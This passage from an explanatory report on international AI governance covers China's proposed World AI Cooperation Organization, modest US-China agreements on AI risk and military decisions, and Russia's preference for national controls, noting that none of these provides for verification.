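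China speaks more favourably of international oversight. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, regards as an attempt by Beijing to set the rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a United Nations framework. This is a much weaker position than agreeing to let inspectors into Chinese data centres. China supports the cutoff treaty, for example, but is not open about its own plutonium.

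The two governments have agreed on some modest steps. In September they set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these announcements provides for inspections. Neither government could tell whether the other was keeping the promise about military decisions, because it concerns who makes a decision and not how many machines a state owns.

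Russia told the Security Council in September that states should decide on AI controls at the national level. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus. The Conference on Disarmament also requires consensus, which has let Pakistan block the cutoff talks.
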